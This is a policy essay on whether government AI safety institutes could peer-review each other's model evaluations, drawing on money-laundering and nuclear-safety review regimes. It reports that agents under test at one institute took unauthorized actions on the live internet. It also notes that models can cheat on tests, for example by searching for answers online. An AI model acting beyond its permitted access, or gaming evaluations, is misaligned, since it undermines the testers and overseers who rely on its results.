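# Can AI Safety Institutes Credibly Review Each Other's Evaluation Work?

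## What the institutes do together now, and what a review would add

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI systems to find out what those systems can do and how they behave. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023; these are now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union have since set up similar bodies. Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to create one, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). Most institutes mainly run evaluations, which are empirical tests of AI models. An institute might test whether a model can break into a computer network without human help, then report the result to ministers, the company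 that built the model and sometimes the public.

When one government's institute reports that a model is or is not dangerous, other governments have to decide whether to believe it. Most of them cannot repeat the test. Private companies own the most capable models and choose who gets access before release, and institutes keep the details of their work on weapons and hacking to themselves.

In some other fields, governments have answered this kind of question with peer review, in which officials from several countries examine the work of another country's government body against an agreed standard. Countries review each other this way on money laundering and nuclear safety. The AI institutes cooperate closely, but none of them formally reviews another.

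### The Network

Ten of the institutes work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the Network at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Italy and Germany had signed the founding statement and were potential members, but the US government announced that September that Kenya would take the last place for the time being, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The ten members first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair.

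The institutes founded their network as a forum. Its *Mission statement* (2024), issued under the original name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, lists four areas of work: research, testing, shared approaches to interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. It qualifies each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Under testing, members may run joint exercises and share results from their domestic evaluations, but no member promised to open its own work to inspection.

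The members do run tests together. Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint testing exercise, using Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. According to the fact sheet on the Network's launch (2024) from NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, the purpose was to explore the methodological problems of testing across languages and cultures. The testers covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages and "closed-domain" hallucinations, which are statements not supported by the text given to the model. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. The exercise did not grade the institutes. Because the model was public, nobody had to ask a company for access or show a partner anything secret, two of the harder problems that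 a real review would face.

The network's leadership and name changed in 2025. Members discussed a new name at a meeting in Canada but dropped it because some objected, the head of the South Korean institute told Yoo (2025) in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*. They adopted the present name in San Diego that December, and the United Kingdom became Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members also wrote down the principles of good testing they agreed on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says evaluators should fix a test's objective in advance, explain their methods and uncertainties so that others can in principle repeat the work, and check their results for faults even when money is short. Members left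 open how much to disclose and how strict a common report template should be.

The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference. Members showed each other their tools and compared the difficulties of testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. They had just completed a first best-practice document, which addresses third-party evaluators and covers only automated tests. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names further guidance, especially on agents, as the next step, but does not mention assessing the members themselves.

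Two agreements from the autumn of 2026 come somewhat closer to mutual examination. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, nine governments and nine companies committed to publishing the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardized format and to creating a public repository. Four members of the Network signed: Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom. The United States did not, and the text does not specify who decides which findings are sensitive. A month earlier, the British and Canadian governments had agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). An official on exchange would probably see the other laboratory's work better than a visiting inspector could, but would be there as a colleague and would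 not assess the work against a standard or write a report on it.

### What a review could examine

Suppose an institute gives a model a hundred hacking tasks, the model solves twelve, and the institute reports that the risk is low. A government that doubts this conclusion could ask about four things.

A review can check the result itself, such as whether the model really solved twelve tasks. Reviewers can read the transcripts, which record what the model did at each step, rescore them and check the arithmetic. If they have access to the same model, they can also rerun the tasks. This is the narrowest question a review can address and the easiest to settle.

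A correct count can still come from a poor method. The model might have solved forty tasks with better instructions, more attempts or more suitable software tools. Evaluators use the term elicitation for drawing out the most a model can do. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the Network's best-practice document, warns that an evaluation without effective elicitation can seriously misestimate a model's abilities. The choice of tasks matters too, since a hundred puzzles from student competitions may reveal little about an attack on a hospital. Agreement between institutes is only limited evidence that their method is sound. Several national institutes use Inspect, the testing software that UK AISI developed (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Two institutes that run the same tasks with the same tools and the same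 weak instructions will both get the same misleadingly low score.

Laboratory practice and security affect the reported result less directly. They include whether the institute keeps complete logs, who can access the models that companies have lent it, and what prevents a dangerous system from leaving the test environment. In July 2026, agents under test at UK AISI took unauthorized actions on the live internet. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) discusses the incident and concludes that the German institute's own security should face the same scrutiny that it applies to companies. Poor security does not necessarily make any result wrong, but it affects whether a company or a foreign government will give the institute anything sensitive. Reviewers could hardly judge security without a visit.

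The last object of review is independence, meaning who decides which models the institute tests and who can hold back a finding. Companies may put pressure on an institute because it needs their cooperation to test unreleased models, and Wählisch points out that criticizing a company too forcefully could put future access at risk. The institute's own government may also apply pressure. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), US CAISI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and its staff report to the White House. An institute in such a position could mislead other governments without saying anything false, by publishing its reassuring results and withholding the alarming ones. Checking the published results would not reveal this, so reviewers would need a list of the tests that the institute finished but never published.

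### Peer review and its neighbours

Other kinds of checking overlap with peer review, and it is easy to ask one of them to do the work of another.

Replication means that someone else repeats a test and compares the results. It is the best check on a single result, but a failed replication does not show which laboratory made the mistake, and a successful one does not show whether the method is good, for the reason given above. An audit compares an organization's records and conduct with the rules that bind it. The auditor is normally an outsider with a right to see those records, and need not be able to do the work being audited. An auditor could establish that an institute followed its own protocol for testing biological risks without being able to judge whether the protocol was good.

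Accreditation is a formal statement by a specialized body that a laboratory is competent to carry out certain tests. It applies to the laboratory's future work, and the result is usually a yes or a no. Several people want it for the private firms that test AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the UK's national accreditation service certify such firms, with UK AISI helping to set the requirements. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues for a new body whose tasks would include accreditation. Neither proposal settles who would check a government's own institute.

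Peer reviewers do the same job as the people they review, so they know where testers are tempted to cut corners and can judge matters that no checklist covers. They can also look at all four objects together. But their peers will later review them, which gives them an obvious reason to be lenient. The two established regimes deal with this problem in very different ways.

### How governments review each other elsewhere

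The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* lays out the stages of its country reviews, which take up to 18 months. The FATF trains national experts as assessors and picks a team, and the country has no say in the choice. The country submits its laws and regulations. The assessors spend about four months analysing them and draft a rating of technical compliance for each of the FATF's 40 Recommendations, based on whether the required legal framework exists. They then decide which risks and sectors deserve most attention and visit the country to look for evidence of effectiveness in eleven areas, meaning that the system produces results in practice. The country bears the burden of proof throughout. After the visit, the assessors write the report. The country may comment and meet them face to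 face, and independent reviewers read the draft, but the assessors alone decide the text and the ratings they propose. The report then goes to the plenary, the meeting of all members. The draft findings stand unless the members agree by consensus to overrule them, and the country under review has no vote. After a final check for quality and consistency, the report is published, usually about two months after the plenary. Every country remains under monitoring afterwards, and one that makes too little progress on serious deficiencies may face a public warning.

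Nuclear safety has three separate arrangements. One is the Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS), a 1994 treaty that states negotiated after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. It had 95 parties in April 2024. The IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024) describes a three-year cycle conducted mostly in writing. Each party submits a report on its own nuclear safety seven and a half months before a review meeting in Vienna. The other parties can send written questions until four months before the meeting, and the answers are due one month before it. At the meeting, the parties split into country groups, where each delegation presents its report and answers questions. A rapporteur from outside the group drafts a review of each country, which the group's members discuss and agree on. The debates are confidential, but the parties adopt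 a public summary of the meeting by consensus, and each national report becomes public within 90 days unless its country objects. The process includes no inspection and produces no ratings like those of the FATF.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which serves as the treaty's secretariat, also organizes visits. In an Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission, senior regulators from several countries assess another country's nuclear regulator on site against the IAEA's safety standards. These missions take place only at the country's request. The third arrangement is between companies and involves no governments. Nuclear plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, and it sends experienced staff from other operators to inspect plants and report in confidence. WANO's counterpart in AI would be a scheme in which OpenAI, Google and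 Anthropic inspected each other. Of the three arrangements, the IRRS mission is the closest model for the institutes because it sends people to examine a technical public body.

### Where the comparison is weak

The FATF and the CNS review national systems. A mutual evaluation covers a country's laws, its supervisors and how well the system works in practice, and a report under the CNS covers legislation, regulators and the duties of plant operators. A government that receives a bad report can change the law or give its regulator more money. An AI institute is a laboratory, and most of what limits its work is outside its control. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists the lack of regulatory powers as a defining feature of the British, American and Japanese institutes. The EU AI Office, which regulates AI across the European market, was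 the clear exception. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that UK AISI still has no legal power to compel access to models, and that in the autumn of 2026 it went 17 days without early access to new ones, after the White House had asked American companies to hold them back. Reviewers would be wrong to fault the institute for a gap in its testing during those weeks. A fair review would have to separate the laboratory's failings from the decisions of governments and companies.

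Another difficulty is that a small institute cannot prepare for an eighteen-month examination while it goes on testing models. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues put the staff of the American institute at around a dozen, with $10 million in funding, while the British one had around £100 million and dozens of researchers. ABC News still called the American institute "tiny" in November 2026. By the end of an eighteen-month examination, newer models would also have replaced the ones the reviewers asked about. The pool of reviewers is small as well. Because there are only ten members, most of the experts who could judge an institute's work already know its staff, and many have run joint tests with them.

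In one respect, though, an institute is easier to review than a country, because a reviewer of AI tests could measure much of what an FATF assessor has to infer from interviews and statistics. Reviewers can rerun a test if the model is still available and its owner agrees, whereas nobody can rerun ten years of bank supervision to see whether it would have caught more criminals. They can also read complete transcripts, and they can give the institute a model whose abilities they already know and see what the institute finds.

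To deserve trust, a review must be rigorous, which here means that it can produce an unwelcome finding, publish it and make it matter. Reviewers need a standard definite enough for a laboratory to fail, the skill to recognize failure and access to the evidence. They must be able to publish the finding even if the institute and its government object. Someone must then have to correct the fault, explain in public why nothing will change or lose the confidence of the other members. The FATF's procedure provides for all three on paper. The CNS process allows hard questions, but it keeps the debates confidential and requires consensus on the public summary, so a reluctant government has a good chance of softening any criticism in it. The Network's joint tests meet none of the three conditions, because the members designed them to improve methods.

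## The standard a review measures against

Reviewers can fault a government body only for falling short of what the agreed standard requires. The FATF's third round of country reviews, which ended in 2012, shows the effect of this limit. In *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money*, Halliday, Levi and Reuter (2014) studied the reviews that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) carried out in that round under the FATF's rules. They interviewed staff at both organizations, examined four reviews closely and visited three countries. They found that the assessors looked almost entirely at whether countries had adopted the required rules and appeared to be applying them, and paid little attention to whether the rules worked.

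Some of the ratings were hard to believe. Countries with severe corruption and huge flows of illicit money were rated about the same as much cleaner countries on core recommendations. Reviews of Cyprus did not show how much illegal money was passing through it, although this had apparently been widely known for years and reports later linked it to the country's financial crisis. Halliday and colleagues also criticized the quality of the evidence and found that a large share of the assessors had reviewed only one country. But even an expert with good evidence would have struggled to give Cyprus a low mark for its results, because the standard had so little to do with them.

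### The FATF's two scales

In 2013 the FATF adopted a new methodology for its fourth round, which rates every country on technical compliance and effectiveness. For each of the 40 Recommendations, assessors rate the country compliant, largely compliant (minor shortcomings), partially compliant (moderate shortcomings) or non-compliant (major shortcomings). They also rate eleven areas of effectiveness, such as whether the authorities investigate money laundering and punish the offenders, as high (only minor improvements needed), substantial, moderate or low (fundamental improvements needed). A country with an excellent confiscation law and hardly any confiscations can therefore do well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness, as many countries do.

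The fifth round began in 2024 and puts even more weight on effectiveness. According to FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*, the cycle now lasts six years, down from an average of ten in earlier rounds, and reports must recommend specific actions with timelines. Assessors also judge the financial sector separately from other businesses and professions, such as casinos and lawyers, so good controls at banks no longer hide poor ones elsewhere. The FATF amended the methodology again in June 2026, during the round.

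Critics doubt that anyone can rate effectiveness. Nobody has a credible estimate of how much money criminals launder, in any country or worldwide, so nobody can say how much laundering a country has prevented. Halliday and colleagues acknowledged that the 2013 methodology stated its objectives more precisely, but judged them still too vague for assessing outcomes. They added that most countries lacked the necessary data and were unlikely to have it in the foreseeable future. Assessors instead rely on signs of activity, such as the number of investigations, convictions and suspicious transaction reports.

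Activity can rise without affecting crime. In a third-round review, assessors noted that German banks and other firms filed about 7,000 reports of suspicious transactions a year, against some 210,000 in Britain. Germany expected firms to look into a suspicion before reporting it, while Britain expected them to report almost any concern, so the two numbers did not measure the same thing. German reports rose from 7,349 in 2008 to 24,054 in 2014, quite possibly because of the criticism. No one knows whether the additional 17,000 reports stopped any laundering. A government could raise its conviction count just as easily, by prosecuting thieves who deposit the money they stole and leaving professional launderers alone.

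The FATF comes closest to answering its critics in its guidance on the fifth round, which directs assessors to the areas of highest risk, "not just lower-risk areas where it is comparatively easier" to secure convictions. That should make it harder to impress assessors with easy cases, but it does not address the missing data, and the critics' main point still holds.

It is as hard to establish whether an AI institute's work has prevented any attacks as it is to establish how much money laundering has been prevented. But reviewers can check by experiment whether the institute found out what a model can do. A standard for institutes could therefore rate effectiveness using better evidence than the FATF has, provided that it covers only the quality of the measurements.

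### General duties in nuclear safety

The CNS is much less exacting. It obliges its parties to have safety laws and an independent regulator, to keep their reactors at an acceptable level of safety, and to prepare and test emergency plans. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains in *Nuclear Safety* (2010) that these are general principles, not technical standards. A country that disregards them faces no sanctions. Reviewers could object if a country had no regulator, but they have no threshold for acceptable safety.

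The drafters did this because they wanted countries in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, some of which had potentially unsafe reactors, to join and commit to improvements. A stricter treaty might have kept out the countries whose reactors caused the most worry. By 2010 every country with an operating civilian power reactor was a party.

GAO asked 64 parties about the Convention. Thirty-two completed the survey, and interviews brought the number consulted to 40. Most found the Convention useful, especially the duties to set up a strong regulator and to report every three years. But half of those that completed the survey said the lack of performance metrics in the national reports limited its usefulness. Without figures such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns in a year, other parties can read about the measures a country has taken but cannot easily tell whether its plants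 have become safer.

A 50% response rate is low, though GAO found that the countries that replied and those that did not were similar in region, number of reactors and length of membership. The complaint also came from governments that took part in the reviews and had little reason to exaggerate. GAO recommended that the State Department encourage other parties to use metrics, and the department generally agreed. Neither the department nor the US nuclear regulator had formally proposed metrics before then. A later attempt to tighten the treaty failed.

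### What the Network's document would let a reviewer fail

The Network's best-practice document of July 2026 is the closest thing the institutes have to a common standard. The members wrote it for outside evaluators, but reviewers could reasonably ask whether an institute follows advice it helped to write. This would be easier to check for some parts of the document than for others.

The standard begins with objectives. NAAIMES advises evaluators to specify, before they develop or run a test, why they are doing it and exactly which ability they want to measure. A reviewer can check this by comparing dates, and an institute that wrote down its objective after the first run fails this requirement. The glossary describes a stricter version, preregistration, as best practice. This means that evaluators write, review and approve their experiments and a draft report before they start setting up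 the model for testing.

The advice on choosing benchmarks, which are ready-made sets of test tasks, is less strict. Evaluators should document what each benchmark claims to measure, and a reviewer could mark missing documentation as a failure. Evaluators should also consider whether the tasks are too easy or too hard, and whether the model might have seen them in training. Because they only have to consider these problems, an institute that briefly considered whether the model had seen the tasks and dismissed the possibility has followed the advice.

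On comparability, the document separates how evaluators score answers from how they obtain them. It says scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders. If an institute changed its grader between two models and then published a comparison, a reviewer would see the failure in the records. Where another AI model does the grading, evaluators should check its marks against human judgements on a representative sample. A reviewer could fail an institute that skipped this check. But the document sets no minimum level of agreement, so an institute could do the check, find that its grader disagreed with people a third of the time, and keep using it.

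Evaluators may give different models different instructions and settings, depending on what they want to learn. This is reasonable because a prompt that suits one model may reveal very little of what another can do. A reviewer therefore cannot object to unequal treatment until it has established what the institute was trying to find out.

NAAIMES sets one fairly definite rule on elicitation, which is that evaluators should not adjust their prompts and settings on the tasks they use for the final score. It calls doing so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Where possible, evaluators should split the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. They should also record which settings they tried and discarded, and why. The document does not say how much elicitation effort is enough.

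Conduct and logging would be the easiest part to review. Evaluators should keep complete logs of the tested model and any AI grader, and record the model version, the company serving it, the settings and the exact version of the test code. They should also report the uncertainty of their results and check transcripts for refusals, misunderstood instructions and cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online. A reviewer could pick five published results and ask for the logs behind them. An institute that could not produce them would clearly fail this part of the review.

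The larger difficulty is that the document does not cover tests of agents, of a model's safeguards, of how a model tends to behave, or of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. It also excludes building new tests and interpreting results. Take the institute that gave a model a hundred hacking tasks, saw it solve twelve and reported a low risk. Hacking tests usually involve agents, and an institute will often have built the tasks itself. NAAIMES notes that many of its practices suit agents too, so reviewers could apply some of them by analogy. But they would have no agreed basis for challenging the inference from twelve solved tasks to a low risk, the part of the report that other governments care about most.

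A small institute could also excuse almost any omission by pointing to its budget, because the document doesn't say which items an evaluator with few resources should put first. The French institute has since advised, in AISI's summary, starting from the decision that the test will inform, running light tests first to see whether a deeper look is worthwhile, and making the limitations clear in the report. Reviewers could hold even the smallest evaluator to the last of these.

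### Three other candidates

The Network's document builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guideline that US CAISI released in January 2026. Its three parts cover objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The third part would give reviewers some of what the Network's document lacks. However, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST presents the text as an initial draft for voluntary use and asks readers which practices are established and which are only emerging. It would be unfair to fail a foreign laboratory for neglecting a practice that the drafters are not sure is established.

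AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum last updated in December 2025, covers the conditions under which an outside evaluator works. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its requirements. The evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally has access to the model's internal workings. It needs enough time, and enough computing power to explore and repeat tests. It must also control the scope and methods of the evaluation and how the results are presented.

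These conditions are specific enough that an evaluation can fail them. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and could assess eight of them against AEF-1. None of the eight documented all the minimum conditions for its African participants, and two of the eight were the Kenyan institute's contributions to the Network's own joint tests. Adan and colleagues relied on public documents, so some conditions may have been met but not reported, and they say that few academic evaluations anywhere would pass.

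A failure under AEF-1 does not necessarily reflect badly on the institute, since the company may have given it only three days with the model. AEF-1 would work better as a statement attached to each result than as a grade for the institute. Readers rarely get such a statement. *Audit Cards* (2025), a study of existing evaluation reports, found that most omitted the type of access the evaluators had and any conflicts of interest. Requiring every report to state both would add almost no work for an institute, and a reviewer could check compliance in an afternoon.

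*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit of an AI company deserves. At level 1, the highest level auditors currently achieve, they depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and look at the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

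An institute could do excellent work at level 1, because the levels do not grade the auditor. But a reviewer could fault an institute for claiming more than its level supports, for example by declaring a company's safeguards sound after seeing only what the company chose to show it. Reviewers should apply the same caution to themselves, because a peer review based only on files that the institute selected would also deserve limited confidence.

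Most of these texts come from well-equipped organizations. The Network's document is based on an American draft and refers readers to UK AISI's protocol for details on elicitation. Adan and colleagues argue that standards written by those who can already meet them may contain assumptions that fail in poorer settings. The FATF has faced this complaint. According to Halliday and colleagues, its third round pressed the same system on every country, whereas the fourth let countries reach an outcome by their own means. This is an argument for rating institutes on whether their laboratories found what the model could do, not on whether they used the same tools and budget as the UK or US institute.

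### Elicitation as a criterion with four levels

The advice on elicitation shows how the document could be turned into a standard. A criterion could read: "The reported score reflects what the model can do with the effort that the institute's conclusion assumes." The criterion refers to the conclusion because one about amateur criminals assumes less effort than one about a foreign intelligence service. The FATF's four effectiveness ratings could then be applied to this criterion as follows.

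| Rating | What the institute did | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Low | It ran the model with default settings and no attempt to improve them, or tuned its prompts on the tasks it reported, or cannot show what it did. | Run logs and task lists, or their absence |
| Moderate | It tuned prompts and settings on separate tasks, but did not examine whether more attempts or better tools would have raised the score. | A dated record of the split between tasks, and a list of all settings tried, including those discarded |
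| Substantial | It also varied the attempts, the tools and the computing budget, and reported how the score changed. | Scores at each level of effort with their uncertainty, and notes on transcripts of failed tasks |
| High | In addition, a second team with an agreed budget could not raise the score by more than a margin fixed beforehand. | The second team's logs, from tasks that neither team had used for tuning |

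If the institute with the hacking tasks gave the model one attempt at each, with default settings, the reviewers would give the institute a low rating. They would not have to prove that the model could have solved forty. Like a country under FATF review, the institute would bear the burden of proof, so missing records would count against it. Otherwise, a laboratory that kept no logs would fare better than one that logged its mistakes.

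The criterion requires separate tasks but sets no proportions, because fixed proportions could leave too few tasks for a precise result. If the institute followed the suggested split, it might use three of its hundred tasks for exploration, 72 for tuning and 25 for the reported result. A model that solved three of those 25 would again score 12%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 3% to 31%. Twelve out of a hundred would give roughly 6% to 20%. A government might act very differently at the two ends of the wider range. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb. An institute with few tasks might sensibly tune on a smaller share of them, and a reviewer who enforced the percentages would penalise that choice.

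The substantial rating does not require the score to have stopped rising either. UK AISI has found that larger budgets raise success rates on hacking tasks, so a laboratory could keep raising its budget for a long time before the score levels off. For this rating, the institute has to show how the score changed with effort and limit its conclusion to the effort it tested.

Only the high rating depends on an outcome rather than a procedure, and it is the most expensive to check because someone has to lend the second team the model and pay for its work. The members would also have to agree on how far the second team's result could differ from the first. If they chose five percentage points, the high rating would stand if the second team solved 16% of the tasks, but not if it solved 40%. On a small set of tasks, a five-point difference could be chance, so the members would have to set the margin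 and the number of tasks together. They could argue for months, and the institutes with the most to lose would have reason to prefer a wide margin, but the argument would take place before anyone knew whose rating depended on it.

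## Who the reviewers are and who chooses them

To apply a criterion like the one on elicitation, a reviewer has to read transcripts and judge whether a model failed because the task was beyond its abilities or because the institute gave it poor tools. Few people can tell the difference, and most of them probably work for an AI institute or an AI company. The FATF also depends on scarce experts, and has detailed rules for forming them into a team.

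### How the FATF forms a team

FATF member governments volunteer officials for each review. The FATF's President confirms the team through the secretariat, normally at least seven months before the country visit. Under the October 2024 procedures, a team usually has five or six assessors, including at least one legal, one financial and one law enforcement expert. Selection criteria include experience, language and knowledge of the country's type of legal system. The FATF amended the procedures in June 2026.

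Every assessor must first complete a training course, and their performance on it counts in the selection. Under the procedures, at least one assessor should have experience of an earlier review, but only "to the extent possible", so a team could have no one with that experience.

The secretariat makes up for some of this inexperience. Its staff arrange calls, pass on documents and help both the assessors and the assessed country interpret the standard in line with earlier decisions. They also check that the analysis is clear and based on evidence, but they do not set the ratings. Three other experts, who must come from different countries than the assessors, then review the draft for quality and consistency. One of them normally comes from another assessment body. Before seeing confidential material, everyone signs an agreement that obliges them to disclose possible bias and conflicts of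 interest.

FATF does not explain why the assessed country has no say in choosing its assessors. The likely reason is that a government with a choice would prefer officials from friendly countries, and one with a veto could remove the expert who knew most about its weak points. As a minor exception, the secretariat needs the country's consent to add an expert from a regional body, the IMF or the World Bank.

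Because governments volunteer for particular reviews, an ally of the assessed country can offer its own officials. The President would then have to notice the problem and turn them down. According to FATF, an early draft of the procedures went further and proposed that the secretariat consider which countries smaller members wanted to assess.

Keeping the country under review out of the choice of reviewers also has a drawback. Officials told Halliday and colleagues that outside assessors often found it very difficult to understand how a country's history and constitution had shaped its policies. An AI institute could make a similar complaint if its reviewers had never worked under its security rules. It should be able to object to a reviewer and give reasons, as long as someone else decides whether the reasons are good.

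A formula sets the minimum number of staff that each member must supply. A member that falls short by the end of the round in June 2031 will have to pay a charge based on the value of the missing staff.

### Serving officials or a dedicated cadre

The FATF's assessors are mostly officials who have another job. Tom Keatinge, who directed the finance and security centre at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, criticised this arrangement about five years into the fourth round. In RUSI's *It's Time to Reform and Refocus the Financial Action Task Force*, he complained that assessors "squeeze their commitments into evenings and weekends" and may take part in only one evaluation, which he said damages the quality and credibility of the result. He proposed a dedicated group of assessors who meet rigorous standards and have evaluation experience. He also wanted standards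 for the consultants who help countries prepare, and an independent panel to consider the findings instead of the plenary.

Some evidence suggests that inexperience matters. Country officials and IMF staff told Halliday and colleagues that assessors who did only one review caused a disproportionate share of the problems, in both the quality and the quantity of their work. Halliday and colleagues were also told informally that 80% of assessors in the third round had done only one review. These assessors would have filled a smaller share of the places on teams, because the others did more than one review each. For example, if 80 assessors did one review each and 20 did three each, the 80 would fill 80 of 140 places, or 57%. Many assessors would still have been learning the job while reviewing a country whose reputation depended on the result.

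Language adds to the difficulty, although Keatinge raised it as a problem for the countries under review. Most evaluations take place in English, so many governments have to translate complex technical material, and a small administration has few people who can do it well. An AI institute that keeps its notes in Korean or Japanese would have the same problem. Its reviewers could also misread the evidence, because a translated transcript may hide the ambiguity that confused the model.

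The procedures for the current round address part of Keatinge's criticism. The head of an assessor's national delegation now has to support the time the assessor commits to preparation, the visit, drafting and the meetings afterwards. But the assessors are still serving officials, and there are good reasons to keep some serving officials among them.

One advantage of using serving officials as reviewers is that they know how the work is done now. This matters more in AI than in financial supervision, because methods for testing agents change quickly and a full-time reviewer who stopped running tests would soon fall behind. Serving officials also take what they learn back to their own institutions. The reviewed body may accept criticism more readily from someone who has struggled with the same problem, though it may also expect that person to be understanding about its failures. Leniency between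 members is a serious risk that better training would not remove.

A cadre for the AI institutes would also be tiny. If the members reviewed each of the ten institutes every two years, and each review took five people six weeks, the work would total 150 person-weeks a year, enough for three or four full-time jobs. So few people could hardly cover hacking, biology, statistics and laboratory security. It would be more practical to employ three or four permanent staff, have one of them lead each review, and fill the other places with serving testers. The permanent staff would remember earlier decisions, so that institutes with the same fault received the same treatment.

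### The larger teams in nuclear safety

IRRS missions also rely on serving officials, but they use many more of them. The team that visited China for 12 days had 20 senior regulatory experts from 17 countries and four IAEA staff, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*. Both the United States and Russia supplied experts, so technical officials can work on the same review even when their countries have bad political relations. The team for South Korea had 17 experts from 14 countries and four IAEA staff, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA assesses Korea's nuclear safety regulations*. Laura Dudes, a senior official at the US nuclear regulator, led that team.

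A large team can divide the work into specialist topics. It also limits the influence of any single friendly or hostile government, whose assessor is one of 20 rather than one of five. But the host country still has more control than under the FATF, because a mission happens only at its request. It also identifies the policy issues it wants to discuss, although IAEA guidance lets the agency suggest others. The IAEA describes an IRRS mission as "neither an inspection nor an audit" and calls it a mechanism for mutual learning, so having experienced reviewers does not make it a strict review.

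The agency has also had trouble keeping reviewers separate from the people they review. The team that examined the IAEA's own radiation safety rules in 2024 consisted of ten outside regulators and two IAEA staff members, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024). The staff members may only have organized the work, and the outsiders greatly outnumbered them, but a reader who doubted the findings would have a reason to ask what the staff members did.

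The Network could not staff teams of this size. Twenty reviewers would mean more than two from each of the nine members not under review, which is probably too many for the smallest institutes. But it could copy the missions' use of observers. Japan sent one to China, and Austria sent one to the IAEA's own review. An institute with little experience could send an observer to learn how a review works before it has to review others.

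### Which institutes have run the tests

The Network's own joint testing exercises are an obvious place to look for qualified reviewers. Adan and colleagues used the published reports to code what each member did in the pilot of November 2024, the multilingual and cybersecurity exercise of February 2025 and the agent exercise of July 2025. This gives 29 records, one for each of the ten members in the first two exercises and for nine members in the last, which the United States did not join. Seven are blank because the report on the pilot names only its three leaders. The other 22 break down as follows.

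| Institute | Exercises with a known role | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, United Kingdom (each) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Japan, United States (each) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| European Union, France, South Korea (each) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada, Kenya (each) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led an exercise, or one part of one, also ran models, and the leaders built the tools for analysing the results. In the multilingual exercise, for example, Singapore ran the main tests on its own platform, Moonshot. It also wrote the guide that other members used to mark the answers and built the calculator that turned the marks into scores. Members that did not lead ran models in only five of their 14 recorded roles.

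Canada and Kenya are not documented as having run any models, although both did substantial work. Canadian staff translated material into Cantonese and Farsi, marked the models' answers and wrote the analysis for both languages. Kenyan staff marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. For the exercise on agents, they also built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which Singapore then ran on its platform. Canada is a rich country, so lack of money alone probably does not explain the pattern.

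These records are weak evidence of what an institute can do. A blank entry means the report does not mention a role, and reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that documents cannot show whether an institute chose its role or had to accept it. Canada, for example, may have agreed to specialize in languages. The records also cover only joint exercises, and an institute that ran no models in them may run models regularly in its own work.

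Excluding Canadian or Kenyan reviewers on this evidence would therefore be a mistake. The members should assess each candidate individually, perhaps with a practical test. A trainer would give candidates a set of transcripts containing known faults, such as a correct answer that the scoring program had rejected, and count how many of the faults each one found. The members would learn more about a candidate from this test than from knowing which institute employs them.

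A team also needs skills other than running models. In the exercise on agents, automated scorers disagreed with human markers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A Kenyan reviewer who had never set up a test could notice that a scorer had misread an answer in Kiswahili, while an engineer who did not know the language would have to trust the scorer. The Network might have to borrow a reviewer from India's institute to check the Telugu and Hindi results properly, because it has no Indian member.

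### Ties between reviewers and the reviewed

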